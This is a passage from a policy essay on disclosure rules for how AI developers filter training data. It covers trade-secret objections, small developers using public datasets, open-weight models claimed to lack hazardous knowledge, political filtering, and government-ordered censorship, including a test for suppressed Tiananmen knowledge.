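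Industry bodies have opposed even modest requirements. According to Open Future, the technology trade association CCIA wrote that the EU should safeguard trade secrets "at all costs". A coalition opposing AB 412 argued that the bill would expose proprietary information, burden startups and duplicate AB 2013. The worry about duplication is reasonable, because a developer could soon face different forms in Brussels, Sacramento and Washington, and readers would struggle to compare the answers.

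Developers' interests depend on how they obtained their data and filters. xAI's best reason for secrecy is that rivals could copy an expensive method for free. A startup that relies on public datasets has no such method to protect, but it may be unable to answer the disclosure questions. The law firm Goodwin warned that developers using other people's datasets may be unable in practice to check where the material came from or whether it contains personal information.

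### Four hard cases

Engineering Group, the Italian company that trained EngGPT2 on public datasets, is a good test case for how a rule would treat small developers. The company could easily state the purpose of its own copyright filter, but it couldn't calculate removal rates for the filters that the datasets' creators had already run, because it never had the pages they discarded. A workable rule would let it report its own filter, link to the creators' documentation and note where there is none.

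Under a similar rule in the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, companies that build on another developer's model would link to the original developer's disclosure, if that developer had complied, and report only their own significant changes. A filtering law would need the same compliance condition. Otherwise a large company could pay a supplier to filter its data, ask for no records and truthfully report that it knew nothing. AB 412 went further and exempted models trained only on free public datasets. That makes sense for copyright, since owners can search those datasets themselves, but it would be a mistake for filtering, because a public dataset doesn't contain the pages its creators removed.

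Open-weight models need different treatment when their developer says they lack hazardous knowledge. A public statement would identify the subject filtered but not show how much knowledge remained, and an overall removal rate wouldn't help much either. The rule would have to make the developer report the share of relevant documents the filter caught and test results from before and after fine-tuning. The removed documents would have to stay confidential, but a regulator could use them to check the claim before the developer released the weights, since released weights can't be recalled.

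In the United States, the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act might miss this case because it exempts any "fully open-source model" without defining the term. If the FTC applied the exemption to models with public weights but private data, it would exempt the developers whose filtering claims matter most for safety.

Political filtering is harder to expose. A developer could remove a group of news websites because its staff dislike their politics, then publicly describe this as removing unreliable sources. The staff might even believe that. Tests of the model might not reveal the filter either, since Ceron and colleagues found very similar policy positions in differently filtered datasets. Reporting removal rates for left-wing and right-wing pages would require someone to label them, and an American developer could object that the state was forcing it to adopt a contested opinion, as in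 *X Corp. v. Bonta*.

A simpler rule would require developers to list the largest news websites they collected and then removed, with the number of pages lost from each. The list would be factual, and readers could judge the pattern for themselves. A confidential filing would be a poor substitute because officials could use this private record of a company's political choices to pressure it. The Preventing AI Censorship Act, another federal bill that had been introduced but had not advanced as of August, addresses that kind of pressure. According to Steptoe, it would let citizens sue if a federal employee pushed an AI company to limit its training or outputs in ways that violated their First Amendment rights.

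Disclosure to a government can't protect people from political filtering that the same government orders. China's regulators already know what developers must remove because they set the rules. A useful requirement would have to come from other countries where people use the models. In its EU summary, a Chinese developer wouldn't have to mention that it had removed criticism of the Chinese government, because such criticism is legal in the EU, though the AI Office could ask about it confidentially.

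The EU could add a question to its public template asking whether any government required the filter and, if so, what the developer had to remove. European developers would have to answer it too, for example about child sexual abuse material. Chinese developers might risk punishment at home for answering honestly, so some would probably answer vaguely or leave the European market. For an open-weight model, researchers could compare the developer's answer with their own tests. For example, they could ask the model about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, fine-tune it on unrelated text, and ask again. If the model's answers improved, post-training had probably suppressed the knowledge. If they didn't, a filter might have removed it, but the researchers couldn't tell who had ordered the removal.
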